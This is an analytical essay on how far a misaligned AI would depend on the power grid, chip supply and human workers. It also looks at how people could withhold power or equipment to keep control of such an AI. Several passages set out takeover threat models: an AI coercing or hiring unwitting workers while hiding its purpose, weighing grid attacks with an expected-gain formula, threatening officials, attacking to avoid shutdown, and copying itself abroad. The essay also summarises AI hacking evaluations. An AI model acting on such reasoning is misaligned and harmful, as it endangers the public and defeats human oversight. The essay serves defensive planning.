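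The surviving AI systems would eventually need new chips. One proposal is to give up cheap mass production and make them with electron beams. The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extremely complex machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. An electron beam can draw equally fine patterns with a much simpler machine, but so slowly that a factory would need vast halls full of them. No company would pay for that, but an AI with decades to spare might. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that anyone is unlikely to find a way to make AI chips soon without today's massive factories. It is about production that could escape government control in the near term, where a slow and expensive method would matter less than it would to an AI that could wait decades. However, nobody has shown that robots could run even a simple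 chip factory and its supply chain, starting with mining the raw materials.

A remnant could therefore survive in principle, even after the loss of the grid. But the AI would be risking its survival on repairs and factories it had never tried, which is the gamble AI Impacts describes. An AI that was able to wait would have good reason to let people build and test the robots first.

### When AI could do without people

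Cotra sets a higher standard for self-sufficient AI than for a remnant that merely keeps going. If every person suddenly died, the AI systems would have to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely. At first they might fit more copies onto the same chips by improving their software. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build the data centres and power supplies to run them. The machinery must also be in place, so an AI that knew how to run a power station but had no robots there would not qualify.

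Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years and might exist within five. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does.

#### Hands and repairs

Part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robot hands. In their conversation, both agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Lee blames the robots' bodies as well as their software. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. He had earlier written in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few robots, if any, were agile enough to repair overhead power lines or underground cables. Cotra suspects that software is the larger obstacle, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, existing robots could become useful quickly.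 She would like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the problem is a lack of knowledge or only cost.

Lee worries even more about durability. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth buying. He has seen similar promises before. Six years before the conversation, small delivery robots had working hardware and seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Waymo's cars could handle 99 per cent of situations long before they were reliable enough to drive without anyone at the wheel.

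He also expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialised machines with people, which raises output but still requires some workers. For example, a robot bolted to the factory floor might do 99 per cent of a job, while a worker brings it parts and fixes it.

Whether robots could replace the people who keep AI systems running depends heavily on how fast production grows and how much time the robots spend under repair. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do this work, and puts current production of humanoid robots at about 10,000 a year. If production doubled every year, factories would have made about 10 million robots after ten years. A robot that works day and night puts in about four times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week, so 10 million good ones could in principle replace a workforce of that size. But if each robot spent three-quarters of its time under repair, it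 would work only about as many hours as a person. Annual doubling for a decade is also a strong assumption, and Lee does not accept that the trend has begun.

#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because it would be profitable, and that a capable AI could learn others by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first.

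Lee and Cotra also disagree about how profitable this automation would be. Lee points out that chip factories have already automated most routine work, so replacing the remaining staff might not make them much faster. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, answer that the gain would come from building more factories, which is now limited by a shortage of trained people. Their argument seems stronger than Lee's while demand for AI chips exceeds supply. It is weaker further up the supply chain, in mines and small component makers, where automating any one job is less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work once they exist.

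Winding large transformer coils involves everything Lee thinks will be hard for robots, but the shortage of winders gives manufacturers a reason to automate it. An AI population would need transformer factories early on if it were trying to grow, but it could leave them until last if it were only trying to keep running, since its newer transformers might work for decades.

Cotra thinks another route is possible, in which a very capable AI directs laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This would avoid the need for robot hands. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He compares it with flight, where people have built aircraft that outdo birds in some ways but still cannot build a bird.

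#### How many people an AI would need

Moving from full dependence on people to full self-sufficiency would take AI systems a long time, and fewer and fewer people would be essential along the way. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) similarly argues that machines in space could reduce their dependence on human resources in stages. It estimates that a largely machine-run industry beyond Earth is several decades to a century away, even with much better robots.

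Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled workers, with cameras on their heads and an AI speaking through earpieces, might be enough well before robots could do everything. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people put up with it, which he hoped they would not. But he thought it would take far more than a thousand, probably tens of millions. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be there to do the 1 per cent of the work its machines can't.

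Cotra and Lee would both change their minds given the right evidence on how many humanoid robots factories produce, what the robots cost, and how often they break. Cotra also wants someone to map the whole supply chain that supports AI, count the people working in it, and repeat the count over time. Until someone does, both forecasts rest largely on judgement. Lee's examples show that robots can spread slowly even after they become useful. His examples are weaker evidence about a period when AI does much of the engineering, which Cotra expects and Lee discounts.

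### Taking control while still needing people

RAND's 2025 study examined whether AI could cause human extinction, and treated independence from people as a requirement for it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began by hypothesizing that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked at nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. The team could not rule out extinction by the other two, though both would be immensely difficult.

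Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and could keep operating without people to maintain it.

Maintenance matters in this analysis because the AI's first attack would not kill everyone. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to keep running to find them. RAND judged that after so many deaths the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down", in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Una likewise estimates that most power stations would stop within days without staff.

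The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that taking control requires much less than causing extinction. It gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals.

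Comparing an AI to a wartime occupier leaves out the army that had already invaded. The occupiers could also send their own people when local workers refused to work. When Dutch railway staff went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own crews to run some of the trains. An AI without capable robots would have no such replacements, so a strike by power workers would threaten it more than a strike threatened the occupiers.

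A misaligned AI might never have to keep its power on without people, because most of the people it needed would not have to know they were working for it. The tens of millions who now support AI systems drive fuel tankers, staff power stations and make chips in return for wages, and few of them know which programs use the electricity. AI Impacts is right that an AI could hardly enslave or convert so many people in so many countries, but it would not need to as long as their employers stayed in business and somebody paid the bills. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could hire people for whatever else it needed.

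Coercion becomes more practical as the number of essential workers falls. Keeping tens of millions of people at work by threats alone would take something like a state. Cotra thinks that once a few thousand or a few hundred workers are enough, a small group of coerced or willing helpers becomes a serious concern. An AI could also use these helpers to build the robots that would eventually replace them, so it could go from depending on people to being self-sufficient without a moment when everyone saw the danger.

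Ordinary reliance on an AI system might also keep its power on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that could legally and physically switch a system off but have nothing to replace it with. If hospitals, banks and the grid depended on it, their managers would be reluctant to stop it even with good evidence that something was wrong. According to the paper, independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed plans for switching over would all make stopping it less disruptive.

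## Whether an AI would gain by damaging the grid

An AI that draws its power from the grid would harm itself by damaging the grid. Because heavy equipment is slow to replace, lasting damage would be worse both for people and for an AI that needs that equipment. An AI with little of its computing on the damaged grid would suffer little of this harm.

### Outages and destroyed equipment

Most large blackouts leave the equipment intact, so lead times don't affect how long the power stays out. Lead times matter only when equipment is beyond repair and the site can't get a spare or receive power by another route.

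Suppose half of an AI's computing is in an area that loses power, and the sites there hold enough diesel for three days. The AI's loss is the share of its computing affected multiplied by how long that share goes without power.

| Event | Time without power at the affected sites | Loss, as time at full computing |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of 12 hours | None | None |
| Outage of 7 days | 4 days | 2 days |
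| Main transformers destroyed, spares installed in 6 weeks | About 6 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| Main transformers destroyed, new ones with priority | About 12 months | About 6 months |
| Main transformers destroyed, average wait in 2025 | About 29 months | About 15 months |

The AI might wait longer than other customers for power to return. Disconnecting one 100 MW data centre frees about as much power as 80,000 American homes use on average, so officials who had to ration electricity would be tempted to disconnect data centres early. They would probably also send the first spare transformers to cities.

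### Weighing the gain against the loss

Disruption could help a misaligned AI by distracting people, slowing their response to something else it was doing, or weakening a rival. Against this, the AI could lose four things: power for its own chips, deliveries of new chips, the crews and spares that keep its sites running, and its cover. A simple formula puts them together, with every gain and loss expressed in months of the AI's full computing:

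expected net gain = p × T × (g − s − k) − q × D

- p is the chance that the attack does the intended damage.
- T is the number of months until power returns.
- g is what each month of disruption is worth to the AI.
- s is the share of its computing that has no power.
- k is what it loses in each month of disruption through late chips and repairs.
- q is the chance that people trace the attack to it, and D is what it would then lose.

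The next table uses invented values to compare two AI systems. Each has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. If discovered, it would lose 24 months of computing. A month of disruption is worth 0.3 months of computing to either system, and late chips and repairs take away 0.1. The only difference is that half of one system's computing would lose power, and none of the other's would.

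| Time until power returns | Half its computing loses power | None of its computing loses power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| 12 months | −4.2 | −1.2 |
| 29 months | −6.8 | +0.5 |

A longer wait for replacement equipment makes an attack less attractive to the AI that shares the grid but more attractive to the AI with separate power, which would expect a net gain if the wait were 29 months. If the outage lasts only three days, the result is nearly the same for both AIs, because almost all of the expected loss comes from the risk of discovery.

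The formula counts every month of disruption as equally useful to the AI, but the benefit would probably shrink with time as people reroute power and adapt. A short outage could also be far more useful than its length suggests if it stopped people from responding at a decisive moment.

### An AI that wants to survive and grow

An AI's dependence on the grid gives the most protection when the AI shares that grid with people and has long-term plans. If it destroyed large transformers, it would join the same queue for replacements as everyone else and need the same crews. It would also do better to wait, because if efficiency keeps improving at recent rates, an AI with a fixed supply of electricity can do two or three times as much work after a year.

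Such an AI could still gain from a temporary outage, since its own sites would probably keep running on backup power. The main deterrent would then be the risk of discovery.

An AI that expects people to shut it down soon is harder to deter, because it would lose its computing whether or not it attacked. In that case s, k and D fall to nearly zero, and even a small gain could justify an attack. The gain would be large if disruption offered a chance of avoiding the shutdown. An AI could also misjudge the damage. Past cascades surprised the engineers who ran the grids, and an AI that intended a small local outage might cause one that reached its own data centres.

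### An AI that is indifferent to its survival

Some goals don't require an AI to survive, such as completing a short task or causing the damage itself. The AI's losses then don't matter to it, and the formula reduces to p × T × g. Dependence on the grid does not deter such an AI, and long lead times only increase the harm it can do.

Such an AI may have less reason to seek power over people, as AI Impacts argues, but that would not prevent a single destructive act. People would have to rely on the attack being difficult and on their ability to recover from it.

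An AI could also damage the grid by accident, and it can't be deterred from harm it doesn't foresee. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed intrusion may interrupt a service. An AI that was only looking for information could cause an outage even if that was against its own interests.

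### An AI that only threatens

An AI loses no electricity by threatening the grid if people give in. If they refuse, an AI that relies on the same grid must either back down or harm itself. People who understood this would have reason to doubt that it would carry out the threat. They would have the most reason to doubt a threat to destroy equipment, because long lead times for replacements make such an attack more frightening to people but also more harmful to the AI. A threat of short outages would be easier to believe, but the outages would do less harm.

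A threat can work even if officials doubt that the AI would carry it out. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that it would, and that the damage would cost the country $100 billion. Their expected loss is $10 billion, so a demand for $1 billion may look cheap. But paying would invite further demands, and $1 billion spent in advance would buy at least 100 spare transformers at the highest price that Grid Assurance expected to pay.

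Making a threat would also make the AI easier to find. It could pose as a criminal group or a foreign government, but investigators would then be looking for whoever sent the message. The AI's dependence on the grid therefore only partly deters threats. This dependence weakens threats most when officials know where the AI runs and how much it would lose if the grid were damaged.

### An AI with separate power or in another region

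If an AI's computing has its own power supply, or is on a grid that the damage doesn't reach, s is close to zero. The collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids in 2025 barely affected the rest of Europe, so a data centre in Germany would have kept running on grid power. An AI that can copy itself to several continents may not need a power station of its own.

An AI running in data centres with on-site generation could still be harmed by damage to the grid. These data centres usually depend on gas pipelines or fuel deliveries, many of which depend on the grid. Chip production relies on suppliers in many countries, so serious damage in one region could delay chips everywhere. These losses would come later than a loss of power, and would be smaller for an AI that already has enough chips for its purpose. Dependence on the grid would only weakly deter an AI with both on-site power and enough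 chips, and such AIs could become more common as more data centres generate their own electricity.

### What AI systems can do to a company network

Any of these AI systems would first need to be able to do the damage. The best public evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two models, both made by OpenAI, compromised it without human help in every completed run.

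Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Both Astra models also ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

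Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking, and no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the new behaviour suggests that the models can do more than the test measured. That judgement is about the models' ability, and the test did not measure how often they would succeed against alert defenders.

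The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. A model gets that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Since either ability is enough, the rating doesn't show that the models could disrupt a power grid.

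Older evidence goes out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released soon afterwards exceeded that trend.

### Why a power system is different

An intruder who controls the computers on a company network has usually achieved their aim, because the network mostly holds information. In a power system, computers also monitor and control physical machines. Engineers call these systems operational technology, or OT. An intruder could take over a utility's office computers without affecting anyone's electricity.

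An attacker who controls some of the grid's industrial computers may still not cause lasting damage, because spare capacity, protective devices and staff all limit the harm. Many companies run the grid with different equipment, so an attack that works on one may not work on another. But Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading a system can interrupt service. Security improvements may therefore reach industrial systems later than office networks.

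Published tests on industrial systems are fewer and harder to compare. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower, an AI Security Institute simulation, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An updated version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. As in Zero Energy, nobody was defending the network, and the model began with access to it. The AI Security Institute cautioned that such results don't show how models would perform against defended real-world systems.

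In October 2026, Frenos, a cybersecurity company, published a test in which it gave ten unnamed models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Sabin reports that three models produced a workable plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also considered among the most advanced, did so in only 18 to 32 per cent. Frenos tested planning, so we can't tell from the results how many of the plans would have worked.

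The consultancy Booz Allen went further and let models act on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. This is stronger evidence that AI can operate unfamiliar industrial systems, but a laboratory lacks the size, spare capacity and staff of a grid. Both companies also sell security services, so they benefit when customers worry about such attacks.

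In early 2026, attackers used AI tools against a water utility in Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the security company Dragos, describes how Claude did most of the technical work. The attackers got into the utility's office network but failed to reach its industrial controls, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the failure is weak evidence about what an attacker could do now.

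How long an outage lasts also depends on how well staff can work without their computers, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The survey was not specific to electricity companies, but it suggests that losing control systems for a long time would cause trouble even if every transformer survived.

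None of these tests involved destroying a large transformer, so there is much better evidence that AI could cause temporary disruption than that it could destroy equipment that takes years to replace. More capable models would change the earlier comparison mainly by raising p, the chance of success. If p rose from 50 to 100 per cent, the result for the AI with separate power and a 29-month wait would rise from +0.5 to +3.4, while the result for the AI that shared the grid would fall from −6.8 to −11.1. Better hacking therefore adds most to the danger from AI systems whose dependence does not already deter them.

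### Not knowing who attacked

The risk of discovery mattered in every case except the one where the AI doesn't care what happens to it. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" that explored how officials might respond to an unidentified attacker. The researchers ran the two-hour exercise four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council, who had to recommend a response to the president.

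In the first part, a cyberattack had disrupted vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

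The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- Against a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response. Players in all four runs wanted better ways to trace AI attacks. Once they knew about the AI agents, they also wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Many doubted that any response could work after the agents had spread so far.

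An AI might see it as an advantage if officials blamed a foreign government for the damage, because they would not be looking for the AI. But if that mistake led to a conflict over Taiwan, the conflict would threaten the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, and an AI that wanted to grow could lose a great deal.

Confusion about who was responsible would also protect an AI less than it might seem. The players looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, and settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An AI could therefore lose some of its computing power before anyone had identified it.

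The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because the scenario assumed that the AI agents had already succeeded. The players also had no reason to ask whether the agents needed the power systems they had disrupted. Officials who knew where an AI ran and what supplied its power could judge which of the four cases they faced, and whether the AI had more to lose from a long blackout than they did.

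## Whether withholding equipment or power gives people leverage

Officials who know where an AI runs can cut off its electricity, and the companies that make or service electrical equipment can refuse to supply it or service its equipment. Either step gives people leverage only if it changes what the AI does or can do, and if people can bear the resulting losses. Cutting the power reduces the AI's computing whatever its goals are, but threatening to cut it works only if the AI cares about its future and believes that people would follow through.

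### What leverage requires

Six conditions have to hold, at least roughly:

- Few suppliers exist, so others can't replace the ones that refuse.
- People can see who is using the equipment or power, and for what.
- Suppliers can refuse one buyer while still serving everyone else.
- The refusal takes effect before the AI can do without the thing refused.
- People can bear the cost of refusing.
- The suppliers stay on people's side, and the AI can't bribe, deceive or replace them.

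*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) uses similar criteria to explain why governments could regulate AI through its chips. Large collections of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and quantifiable, so a rule can set a threshold. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. Transformers and turbines are also easy to measure, but an inspector can learn from their ratings only how much power a site can handle, not how it uses that power.

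These four properties help a government that regulates companies over many years. Against a misaligned AI, timing matters too:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the refusal to work < time until the AI no longer needs what people withhold

Suppose an AI needs 90 days to secure computing power somewhere else. If people take 60 days to notice and 10 to decide, a measure that works in 3 days succeeds with 17 days to spare. A measure that takes a year to work would fail even if people noticed and decided on the first day.

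### Four levers, from minutes to years

Disconnecting a site from the grid is the fastest way to withhold equipment or power. A utility can disconnect a large data centre within minutes by opening the circuit breakers that feed it, and crews can open them by hand if they don't trust the control system. The site usually buys its grid power from one utility, and few other customers need be affected. But the computers could then run for one to three days on backup power, or longer if the site has its own gas turbines. Stopping them at once requires shutting down the backup power too, which normally means getting the owner's cooperation or sending people into the building.

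Cutting off a site's fuel stops its generators within days. A 100 MW site running on diesel needs about 20 road tankers a day, which are hard to hide and easy to turn back. A site that burns pipeline gas usually stores little of it, so closing the valve on its branch of the pipeline could stop the generators within hours, unless they can also burn diesel. Cutting off fuel has no effect on a site that relies on solar panels.

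Refusing to service equipment or supply parts takes months or years to have an effect. Makers of large gas turbines typically schedule major work on the hottest parts after about 25,000 hours, or just under three years of continuous running. An owner can postpone the work at the risk of a breakdown. Transformers need much less maintenance and may run for decades.

Refusing to supply new equipment doesn't reduce what a working site can already do. It starts to limit the AI when the equipment would have arrived, which could be next month for a transformer that is ready to ship or four years away for one ordered today. Until then, the AI could keep getting more work from the power it has.

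Advanced chips are a useful comparison. According to Sastry and colleagues, one manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. These chips also have fewer uses than a transformer, which might supply a hospital or a steelworks instead. Newer chips do much more computation for the same electricity, so a buyer who can't get them falls behind rivals. But chips are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase, unlike large transformers.

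The scores in the table are judgements of how well each lever meets the six conditions when the AI runs in a large data centre connected to the grid.

| Condition | Disconnect a site | Stop fuel | Refuse service and parts | Refuse new equipment | Refuse new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Strong | Medium | Medium | Medium | Strong |
| Visible use | Medium | Medium | Medium | Weak | Medium |
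| Can exclude one buyer | Strong | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Works in time | Strong | Medium | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Bearable cost | Strong for one site, weak for many | Strong for one site, weak for many | Strong | Strong if aimed at one buyer | Medium |
| Suppliers stay loyal | Medium | Medium | Medium | Weak | Medium |

With all of these levers, it is hard to see what the equipment or power is used for. Most large data centres are easy to find on satellite images, though Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building doesn't reveal which AI models it runs, and most data centres also do other work. Only the owner can provide that information, and an owner whom the AI has deceived may get it wrong.

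The cost of cutting power depends mainly on how many sites people disconnect. By the earlier estimate, an idle 100 MW site costs its owner roughly $2 million a day in lost hardware value. On the same basis, stopping every AI chip that the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $600 million a day. Losing the services that depend on those chips would probably cost much more. A government could order a single site disconnected on a suspicion, but it would want strong evidence before stopping all of those chips.

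Suppliers of new equipment are the least likely to refuse a misaligned AI, because there are many of them, they want orders, and most would not know that an AI was behind an order. It would be much harder to mislead a utility engineer who has been told to disconnect a particular site.

### The refusal of gas turbines to Russia

Western governments have tried withholding power equipment from Russia, first from Crimea and then from the whole country.

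Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and the European Union banned the supply of energy equipment to the peninsula. Crimea still got most of its electricity from Ukraine until November 2015, when saboteurs blew up the power lines and much of the peninsula lost power. Russia brought in mobile gas turbines and connected Crimea to its own grid with undersea cables, which could carry about 800 MW by May 2016. It also planned two new gas-fired power stations of about 470 MW each.

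The turbines for these stations came from Siemens. Its joint venture in St Petersburg had sold four of them to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned firm, for a power station at Taman on the Russian mainland, under a contract that prohibited their use in Crimea. In July 2017 Reuters reported that turbines had arrived in Crimea, and Siemens confirmed that the buyer had moved all four against its will. Siemens sued in Moscow and lost. It also stopped delivering power station equipment to Russian state-controlled customers, and the EU imposed sanctions on people and companies involved. Technopromexport finished the installation without Siemens. The first units started in October 2018 and the rest in March 2019, about a year later than planned.

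The ban failed because Siemens could not control the turbines after delivering them. Nobody outside Russia could take them back, although everybody knew which buyer the ban was meant to exclude and journalists found the enormous turbines before they were running.

After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many more suppliers refused to sell it equipment or maintain what it had. Siemens Energy left the country, and its share of the St Petersburg factory passed to Inter RAO, a Russian power company. GE stopped servicing its large turbines there in 2023. Most of Russia's electricity did not depend directly on these suppliers, because it came from nuclear and hydroelectric stations and from older plants with Russian steam turbines. Owners of Western gas turbines turned to Russian repair firms, locally copied parts and imports through other countries. Russia generated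 more electricity in 2024 than in 2021.

New projects suffered more. Tatenergo, a power company in Tatarstan, had designed a large new unit around a GE turbine and had to redesign it for Russian ones, which delayed it by years. The government let other companies postpone their projects without penalty. Russian manufacturers struggled to replace the imports. Their 110 MW turbine had broken down during tests in December 2017, and even after fixing it they could make only a few large turbines a year. China supplied some substitutes. The Arctic LNG 2 gas export project received only some of the American turbines it had ordered, so its owner, Novatek, changed the design to use Chinese ones for power. The project's first production line started in December 2023, close to the original date.

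Refusing service also gave Russia a way to put pressure on the countries that refused. In June 2022 the Russian gas company Gazprom cut deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to Germany to 40 per cent of capacity, and blamed sanctions for holding up a Siemens turbine that was in Canada for repair. The German government called this a pretext. Canada nevertheless made an exception to its sanctions and released the turbine, but Gazprom didn't take it back and reduced the flow further. Germany needed the gas, so the consequences of the refusal were hard to bear.

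Russia had resources that a misaligned AI might lack, including its own turbine factories, thousands of engineers and courts that ruled in its favour. An AI without a friendly government could find a ban much harder to get round. But suppliers can't refuse a buyer they don't know about, which would give the AI an advantage Russia lacked. Russia's experience suggests that refusing to sell equipment can delay new power stations by a year or more, while existing ones keep running for at least a few years. Refusal is therefore unlikely to quickly stop an AI that already has what it needs.

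### Powers to disconnect data centres

In 2026, American officials gave the grid operator PJM a limited power to disconnect data centres, for reasons unrelated to misaligned AI. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy issue temporary orders in an electricity emergency. According to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), an order of 26 January allowed PJM to direct backup generators at data centres and other large customers until the end of that month. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* reported that the department granted a similar request during a heat wave in May.

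PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), sent on 27 June before another heat wave, sets out how PJM would use the emergency authority on sites that draw 50 MW or more. PJM would first use all available power stations and its usual means of reducing demand. If that wasn't enough, it would have local electricity companies help these sites switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, disconnecting them from the grid if necessary. It would lower the voltage or cut off ordinary customers only after that. PJM also asked the Department of Energy to set aside pollution limits on the generators. Betz reported in *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* (2026) that PJM got the authority.

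The procedure shows that grid operators can plan to disconnect large data centres quickly and selectively. PJM's members, who include power companies and large customers, overwhelmingly supported it. But it was designed to keep the computers running on other power, and members might have been much less supportive if it had shut the computers down. The data centres that disconnected from the grid in July 2026 also switched to their own generators, according to PJM (2026), so an AI in them could have kept working until the fuel ran out.

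The orders also last only a few days and apply only when electricity is short. They don't let PJM disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing. A government that wanted to do that would need another legal basis and would probably have to find it quickly.

Attempts to create lasting powers have met more resistance. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected a complaint seeking to establish PJM's right to refuse large customers it couldn't serve reliably, though it was considering related questions in other cases, according to RTO Insider. In July PJM proposed a register of large users whose power it could reduce during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It objected to PJM's rules for customers who had not arranged matching new generation, finding that they intruded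 on states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM will still change how it tracks very large new users (Breslin, 2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

#### Using grid connections for AI safety

A 2026 proposal would use the electricity system as a safeguard against dangerous AI. Anyone who wanted to connect a very large data centre would have to disclose its owners and main customers, and whether it would train or run the most advanced models. Independent auditors would check the answers. Sites that complied might be connected sooner or on better terms, while those that didn't might get less power or none. Owners would have to report major changes after opening, such as a new class of model or more backup generation.

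The proposal also includes emergency powers. Authorities would agree in advance on who could order a site to stop and what evidence that person would need. They would also know which hospitals or banks depended on the site. Each site would have a manual shutdown that also cut off its backup power. Grid operators would carry out the orders but would not have to judge whether an AI was dangerous.

There are some precedents for restricting power to particular kinds of computing. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power company, has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency miners and can make them cut their demand to 5 per cent of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. In Singapore, companies that want to build data centres must compete for a limited amount of capacity. When Kazakhstan ran short of electricity, its grid company cut off cryptocurrency miners. These measures were meant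 to save power, but they show that an electricity supplier can treat one kind of computing differently from another.

Disclosure may be the most useful part of the proposal, because withholding equipment or power only gives people leverage if they can see how it is being used, and that use is not fully visible now. Disclosure would also cost less than disconnecting anything. The proposal's weakest point is that a company could avoid conditions on grid connections by building its own power station, so the rules would have to cover private generators too. A government could also abuse the authority to order disconnections by switching off its opponents' computers, so the proposal calls for time limits and later review of each order.

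### An AI with copies in many countries

These powers apply only within a country's borders, but an AI can copy itself to another country in hours. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options the United States could use on its own, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival.

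The first is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. Vermeer found its effect on data centres highly uncertain, since buildings shield the equipment inside. It would take a great many explosions to reach enough of the world, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people needed more than the AI did.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. However, Vermeer doubts anyone could shut it down completely, because it has so many alternative routes controlled by so many organisations. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet.

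He also considers releasing other AI programs to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to hunt it down. He thinks these might be more likely to work than the other options, but they don't exist yet. Programs with enough freedom to succeed might also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. He was looking for options with global reach, so he left out cutting power to individual data centres. Where authorities can identify the targets, he thinks such local measures would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. He also assumes that the AI might already be able to survive without people to maintain it. His pessimism therefore applies most to an AI that people have long failed to stop, and less to one that still depends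 on a few large sites and their staff.

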